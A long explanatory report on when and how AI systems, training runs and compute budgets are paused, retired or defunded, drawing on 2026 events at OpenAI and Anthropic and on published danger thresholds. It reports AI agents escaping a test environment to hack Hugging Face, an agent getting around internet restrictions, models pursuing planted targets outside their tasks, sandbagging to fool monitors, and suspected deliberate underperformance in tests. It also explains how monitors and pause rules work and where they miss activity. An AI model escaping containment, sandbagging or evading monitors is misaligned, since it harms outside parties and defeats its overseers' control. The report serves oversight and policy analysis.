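# Criteria for Shutting Down, Pausing or Defunding AI Systems and Compute Budgets

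## What can be stopped, and who can stop it

Companies, public agencies and funders regularly stop AI systems. A developer halts training after a model does something unexpected, a ministry cancels an algorithm that has harmed people, or a firm closes one product to free chips for another. Such stops take several forms. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Retirement ends users' access to a model, though the developer may keep the model itself. Decommissioning takes a whole system out of service and requires someone to deal with its data, hardware and access rights. Defunding withdraws money or computing capacity. The options depend largely on the stage a system has reached.

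### How developers build and use a model

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The model's weights store what it has learned, as numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the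 model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They alternate this with testing until the model meets its specification.

Reinforcement learning often gives a model tools, such as the ability to run code, so the model can affect other computers long before any customer uses it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted such training runs, along with its own staff's use of new models, among its highest-risk work. Models can also do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

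After testing, a company may use the model internally, offer it to a few partners or release it to the public. Most users reach a model only through a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

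All of this needs compute, the capacity of the chips that train and run AI. Compute is usually measured in accelerator-hours, each of which is one specialised chip running for one hour. A training run that occupies 50,000 chips for 60 days uses 72 million accelerator-hours. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At that price, the run would cost $108 million to $216 million.

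The run that produces a finished model is a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released made up the rest. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but they suggest that a developer said to have "stopped training" can halt one large run and continue most of its research. According to Fortune's account of OpenAI's August announcement, the largest planned runs were on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued.

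Serving users competes with research for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and finds that the company split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and inference.

### What a stop can reach

| What stops | How reversible the stop is | Example |
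|---|---|---|
| A single activity | Easily; work can resume piece by piece | OpenAI's halt to tool use in its research clusters, July 2026 |
| A training run | Fully, if the developer has saved the weights; the lost time is gone | OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, 2026 |
| A release | Fully; the developer can release later | Mythos 5, open only to selected partners |
| A deployed model | Fully, if it runs on the developer's servers; not at all, if the weights are public | Fable 5, offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
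| A whole system | Poorly; deleted data and dispersed staff do not come back | Government algorithms that agencies have cancelled |
| A project's budget | Partly; money can return, but people and chips may have moved on | OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator |

A reversible stop can still be expensive and delay research. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a developer that restarts a run does not recover the lost time. A developer can also make a reversible stop permanent. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI permanently ended one training run in September 2026 after an agent (a model that acts on its own through tools) got around its internet restrictions, although nothing technical prevented the company from continuing.

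Whole systems are the hardest to bring back because so much depends on them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, an Australian government standard, treats decommissioning as an operation on the entire production system, distinct from retiring a model or dataset within it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text for builders of systems that handle personal data, lists the steps. The team maps everything that feeds the system or depends on its output, warns the people affected, records why the system is closing and, for critical services, runs the old system alongside its replacement for a while. Then it erases the personal data, for instance by destroying the encryption keys. The model's weights may need erasing too, since a model can memorise details about individuals. Erasure is irreversible, so a careful team resolves any doubts about the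 closure first.

### Three reasons, three kinds of evidence

People stop AI systems because they are dangerous, because they work badly, or because the resources would do more good elsewhere.

The decision to stop an AI system because it is dangerous usually rests on a forecast, since the point is to act before the harm. The relevant evidence is what the model can do, what it tends to do without being told, and whether its safeguards hold. A single event can justify a stop if it breaks an assumption on which the safety argument depended. In OpenAI's September run, for example, the agent only put some questions to an outside chatbot, but the company had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet.

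Performance has to be measured over time, because a deployed model can get worse without any change to its weights as the world drifts away from the data it learned from. An overall average can also hide a failure. For example, an audit may find that a face-recognition model misses darker-skinned people more often than others. The first response is normally to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Stopping the system is justified only if the evidence shows that these repairs have failed or cost too much, and that its replacement, perhaps a human clerk, does better.

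A safe and accurate system can also lose its funding or compute because of opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money or chips. Judging this means comparing prices and expected returns, and ignoring money already spent, which is a sunk cost that no decision can recover. The comparison has become easier now that there is a market for compute. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which builds its own AI models, now rents part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, so SpaceX can compare the value of an internal project with what a tenant would pay for the same chips.

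Danger and cost can both figure in one decision to stop a system. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models at work uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a safeguard against danger also makes a system more expensive to run. The two reasons still need to be considered separately, because they imply different conditions for restarting. Better safeguards may allow a system stopped for danger to restart, but they don't help a product that closed because its chips were more profitable elsewhere.

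### Who can stop what

The developer can stop more than anyone else. It controls the training clusters, the weights and, if it serves the model itself, every user's access. But it may not be able to stop a run quickly. In September, OpenAI's automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

A customer can stop only its own use of an AI system. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered all products of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon could not switch Claude off for anyone else.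 The appeal ruling in its favour did not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Funders control whether future work gets money and chips. A parent company such as Google or Meta decides how many of its chips its AI laboratory gets. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, so those companies also have some leverage, within the terms of their contracts. Cutting off money or chips can end research and make a service impossible to run, but it does not destroy the weights, which another backer could pay to run again.

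Regulators' power to stop an AI system depends on existing law. In June 2026 the US government had no legal power designed for stopping an AI model. President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up voluntary inspections but did not create a power to block releases, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). The Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) described the measure as unprecedented for AI models, although earlier administrations had restricted exports of chips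 and supercomputers.

Courts mostly decide whether a stop ordered by someone else stands. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic through designations under two statutes, and courts ruled differently on each. In August 2026 a district court in California set aside one designation because its statute required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It read the second statute to cover anyone who manipulates how a product works, whatever the motive, and found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified.

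### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of these powers depend on there being something to switch off. A closed model can be switched off because every request goes to servers run by its developer or the developer's partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so users run their own copies on their own machines and no requests pass through the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that such a model is impossible to retract because it has no central point of control.

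Once a model's weights are public, only partial measures remain. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it does not stop a determined person who has a copy or knows where to find one. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and users can remove the original's safeguards by training it further. Hidden markers in the weights or the output may help to trace copies, but they are harder to preserve in open models than in closed ones, and tracing a copy does not disable it.

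The developer can also end support and stop releasing new versions, which eventually hurts users. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that organisations building on other people's open weights may reach a "dead end" when releases stop, because they cannot rebuild the model with different data or a different design from the weights alone. They can still run the model they have and train it further, so ending support affects legitimate users slowly and hardly affects someone who wants the model for one harmful purpose.

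Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but they thought security at some developers might not stop sophisticated attackers. For open models, the decision to stop has to come before release. Developers can ease this constraint by first giving progressively larger groups access to the model, as long as the early groups use it on the developer's servers and don't receive the weights.

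### The six parts of a decision

A decision to stop involves a criterion (the rule for when to act), evidence, a weighing of costs and benefits, a decision-maker, execution and a condition for restarting. The Fable 5 affair had all of these, but some were flawed.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, should prompt them to act. The evidence for stopping Fable 5 was a report by Amazon researchers, who had induced the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. This argument concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what exists without it. It is relevant to whether the stop achieved anything, but it would not show that the capability itself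 was harmless.

The government did not publicly weigh the loss to users against the security gain. Its letter gave no specifics about the concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the decision, and Anthropic carried it out. Because the company had no nationality check, the suspension went much further than the order.

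The condition for restarting emerged only in negotiation. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them proactively. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often, so the restored model is slightly less useful than before.

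## Published danger thresholds and how they trigger a pause

In the Fable 5 affair, the US government and Anthropic had no agreed rule for when a danger justifies a stop. Some AI developers have written such rules for themselves in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls them if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model proves to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer holds the model back until specific precautions are in place.

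### The parts of an if-then commitment

A commitment based on a danger threshold specifies a capability, a test for it, the safeguards required if the test is positive, and the consequence if those safeguards are missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical example for biological and chemical weapons.

A model reaches this threshold if it gives "novices", people with only a basic technical background, enough help to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, the threshold would rise over time, because testers would compare each new model with last year's.

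OpenAI tests the model for the sensitive knowledge needed at each of the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals could be mistaken for ignorance, and gives it the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do.

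Each automated test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. An internal advisory group reviews the scores and can ask for slower, more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or an outside assessment, before it makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement.

A model over the threshold needs security against theft of its weights and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users, or give access only to people it trusts. If the advisory group is not satisfied with these measures, it can recommend better ones or a more limited release, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

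### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI applies this method to three areas where it thinks AI could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Enables a novice to make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle itself when connected to equipment |
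| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully |

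A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI can keep developing the model under suitable security, but must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale.

A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. The reasoning is that a model able to break into well-defended systems could do so from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's less capable models did in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face.

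For all three areas, the instruction at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published this text in April 2025, the trigger for halting was clear, but the company had not specified those safeguards. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it got one.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

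On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It did not claim that tests had demonstrated them, but preliminary results and expert opinion were strong enough that it decided to treat Astra as possibly over the threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

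The evidence became firmer over the next three weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the test has become too easy, and OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public only that summer, in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

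Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had considered two dangers, malicious users and a model acting without authorisation. On malicious users, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures cover the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. To test for unauthorised actions, it recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, gave the models very hard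 tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out the Critical level, but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. A large training run for future versions had resumed on 28 August, four days before the company formally declared the threshold crossed. Work could restart only once it met the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

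It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The company did not halt all development of Astra but continued smaller-scale work under the stricter controls, which is consistent with the framework if those controls were the Critical standard that OpenAI had yet to specify. But OpenAI wrote the standard after it needed it, so outsiders had no previously published text to compare with what the company did. The controls may well have been adequate. The refusal figures and the planted-target test are better evidence than most developers publish, though OpenAI designed and ran both.

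### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and wrote that it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was already in progress because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There is no public sign that OpenAI had finished the rewrite by the end of November.

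When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching that level but had not done so in time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a 17 November safety report on two newer models, still uses the same three areas and High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the system card, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. The conditions that would make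 OpenAI stop are spread across the 2025 framework and a series of later posts.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before the first version of OpenAI's framework. Until February 2026, the policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. Each level was a set of safeguards, which were stricter at higher levels. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade its security, its protections for deployed models, or both to the ASL-3 standard.

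Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of changes to the policy. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development.

In October 2024, Anthropic also described its future ASL-3 safeguards, which it called non-binding. To prevent misuse, it planned to vet partners that needed looser restrictions, filter requests and answers in real time, analyse conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. To protect the model weights, it planned to require several people to authorise access to them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its ability to control a model fell behind the model's capabilities,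 but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to Karnofsky, the first version listed capabilities the company intended to test for and stronger protections it might require depending on the results. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and expected it to evolve significantly.

| Framework | How precise is the trigger? | How precise is the required action? | How precise is the restart condition? |
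|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Partly: OpenAI describes the ability in words and uses test scores as indicators | Clear: no release without safeguards | Loose: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Partly: terms such as "many" well-defended systems leave room for judgement | Clear on paper: halt development | Loose: OpenAI must first specify a Critical standard |
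| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2023 to 2025) | Partly: Anthropic named thresholds for weapons and AI research | Clear: upgrade to the ASL-3 standards | Fairly clear: finish the upgrade to the ASL-3 standards |
| Google DeepMind (first version, 2024) | Open: a list of capabilities to test for | Open: protections that the company might require | Karnofsky mentions none |

The developers in the table are more precise about what they will do than about when they must do it or when they may start again. That suits a company that wants to keep its options open, but it also reflects how much harder it is to define in a sentence how dangerous a model has to be than to promise not to release it.

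### Vague thresholds

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems. OpenAI's published account of Astra includes detailed examples from one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI interpreted the threshold cautiously, but another company with the same results could have argued that two or three systems are not "many".

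"Sufficiently minimize" is just as vague, since two safety teams could agree on every measurement of a safeguard and still disagree about whether it was sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the 2025 version was better organised than its predecessor, but that its sections on safeguards generally do not set any level of assurance. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

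Numerical thresholds could replace the adjectives, but they are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and tests quickly become outdated. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have reached that threshold, but so might a weaker model that had seen the answers in training. Anthropic had a similar problem in the first year of its policy, which required tests to leave a sixfold safety margin so that a warning would come well before a scaled-up model became dangerous. The company later admitted that it had no technique for predicting such margins with confidence and had relied on observation and rough estimates.

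### Tests that settle nothing

Even a well-defined threshold is useless if the tests cannot show which side of it a model is on. Tests can overstate the danger if the model has already seen the answers, or understate it if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, that when experimenters pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Still, the finding makes a low test score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

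The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November, gave contradictory results. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in his blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's own scores at the High level fell slightly. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with new threats. Mowshowitz suspects the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. The results may also differ because the tests measure different skills, and the published data do not separate the two explanations.

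Anthropic had the same problem with a threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed argument about the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

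This is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, and OpenAI did much the same on 7 August. Both companies took precautions when they could no longer show that the capability was absent, instead of waiting for proof that it was present. OpenAI's framework also lets the company use a conservative upper estimate of a model's true ability in cases of sandbagging. However, a cautious rule will sometimes hold back harmless models, and it will do so more often as tests become less informative. If no test can rule out a danger, every new model counts as over the threshold, and the decision depends only on whether its safeguards are good enough.

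### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Crossing its own threshold can delay a company's products and inconvenience its customers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned customers, including people who repair software, that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. Because the company also runs and interprets the tests, these consequences give it a reason to choose an easier test or read an ambiguous result favourably.

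The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In August it acted on preliminary results, before it had to, and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. In November it declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. But *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

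August was also an unusually favourable time for OpenAI to be honest. One of its models had just broken into another company's systems, so the public and the government were watching. The commercial harm was moderate, since Astra was on sale within two days of being formally designated Critical. Declaring a Critical rating in cybersecurity also has some commercial benefit, because potential customers can infer that the model is exceptionally good at a valuable job.

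None of this would hold for the Critical level of AI self-improvement, where a halt would stop the work that gives a company its lead. OpenAI defines this level partly by a research agent better than any human scientist, which is a matter of judgement. The alternative, measurable sign is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited for the measurable sign would have built at least three new generations before it had to halt. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator, but a company under commercial pressure could still choose to wait for it.

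Outside testers reduce the problem if they have enough access and can publish conclusions that the company dislikes. The disagreement over GPT-6.2's biological abilities came to light only because OpenAI had invited several of them. Another remedy is to hold competitors to the same thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI proposed around 30 November that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Developers would first have to show that people can still monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would give companies less reason to hide a crossing, though a company could still gain by being the only one to cheat.

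### The case for early, revisable commitments

Karnofsky accepts much of the criticism but draws a different conclusion. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a reactor accident because they study a limited set of failures, and drug regulators can measure a medicine's effects on indicators they choose in advance. Nobody can yet do this for AI. Assessing the risk from weapons, for instance, would require knowing which steps AI makes easier, for whom and by how much, and there were no past cases to study. Firm answers might come only after dangerous systems exist, and reaching the maturity of other industries could take decades.

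He therefore opposes both halting AI development and delaying regulation until risk management matures. He proposes that companies develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing an imperfect version early, finding its faults in use and revising it. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve open questions.

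Astra gives this argument some support. A vague rule from 2025 led OpenAI to look for a specific ability, notice when it could no longer rule it out, and tighten its security within days. If the company had waited for a rigorous standard, it probably would not have had a label for what it found or a ready reason to slow down. Anthropic's experience is similar on a smaller scale. In 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, including tests that ran three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used them to rewrite its policy.

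Companies can loosen their rules as easily as improve them when they revise them. After running three days late on its tests, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. In its own 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, reasoning that Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Each change can be defended, but a series of reasonable changes can still leave a company with a threshold that never triggers a pause.

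How often a company revises its rules is therefore a poor guide to whether they are improving. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the sixth-newest change to its safeguards may matter less than its decision to give up the promise to pause. OpenAI has revised its framework much less often, yet it slowed Astra under the old text. The timing of a revision is a better test. A company that rewrites a threshold while its models are still far below it is probably learning, but one that rewrites a threshold a model has already reached should have to show that the new rule would have stopped the model if the old one did.

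## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back models or postponed new ones for safety reasons. A published capability threshold contributed to only one of these decisions, OpenAI's slowdown in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Incidents, poor test results and a general view that safety work needed more time led to the others.

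| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face attack, then Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | 18 August, after the two weeks were over |
| Anthropic, July to August | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | 1 September, after most of the training had resumed |
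| OpenAI, September | A research model gained internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | 25 September, during the pause |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Permanent; a successor came out in November | 28 September, before the planned release |
| Anthropic, November | None; the company called it proactive | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | 30 November, during the delay |

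### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had paused staff access to one of its own models, which it had trained to work on a single task for a long time. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to act in ways nobody wanted. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI explained that it paused access because staff had seen new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and that it used those failures to design new tests.

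The same day, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Thousands of agents had left their test environment, and hundreds had joined the attack.

OpenAI stopped its research in stages. It first cut off models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to isolate its research systems better, extend its monitoring and do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

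Smaller training runs, other research and customer product work continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, which should have reduced delays to the work it needed for a restart. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delayed research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

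Most paused work could resume once it met the new security requirements. One requirement is that no single compromised component can give a model unauthorised internet access. Engineers can test this requirement by trying to break it. For the largest planned reinforcement learning run, however, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", which it hoped to get from smaller runs. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell when it had met this condition.

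It is unclear whether the largest run has resumed. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and this may well be the run it had held back. If so, it must have stopped the run again in September, when it paused all training of its most capable models, and could have continued it from 1 October. But OpenAI's announcement of the October restart, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, refers only to frontier models in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November statement proposing limits on superintelligence, does not mention the run either.

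### The 30-minute rule

One lasting result of the summer is a rule for stopping a model while it is working. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern.

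If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff can therefore stop a model on doubt alone, without showing that it is doing harm. This makes sense because a mistaken pause costs little. Pausing a run on 50,000 chips for half an hour would waste 25,000 accelerator-hours, worth $37,500 to $75,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. However, the clock starts only when the monitors notice something, so activity that they miss can go on indefinitely. OpenAI also "expects" a pause, which leaves the teams some discretion.

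OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, an evaluation that uses a million accelerator-hours of inference would need about 200,000 more for monitoring, which would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

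Over a year, this overhead could delay research more than the pause did. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year. If a company has a fixed number of chips and must use 20% more compute for monitoring, it can do only 1/1.2 as much of the monitored work, a loss of 17% for as long as the monitoring lasts. This comparison overstates the difference, because the overhead does not apply to pretraining or other work that OpenAI does not monitor this way. Still, the permanent safeguard is probably a larger commitment than the pause, which received most of the attention.

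OpenAI has some evidence that the monitoring is worthwhile. When it replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with the new system switched on, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, that was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is a favourable test, since the engineers who built the system already knew about the attack. Even so, 30 hours would have given staff plenty of time to stop it.

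### The 11-day pause in September

In mid-September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on finished models and given too little attention to their development. He said OpenAI now wrote a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run it expected to make a model substantially more capable. He added that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

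Days later, OpenAI stopped a training run after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September while working on a search task that it should have done offline. OpenAI had ruled this out in its safety case for the run, but had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The monitors did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

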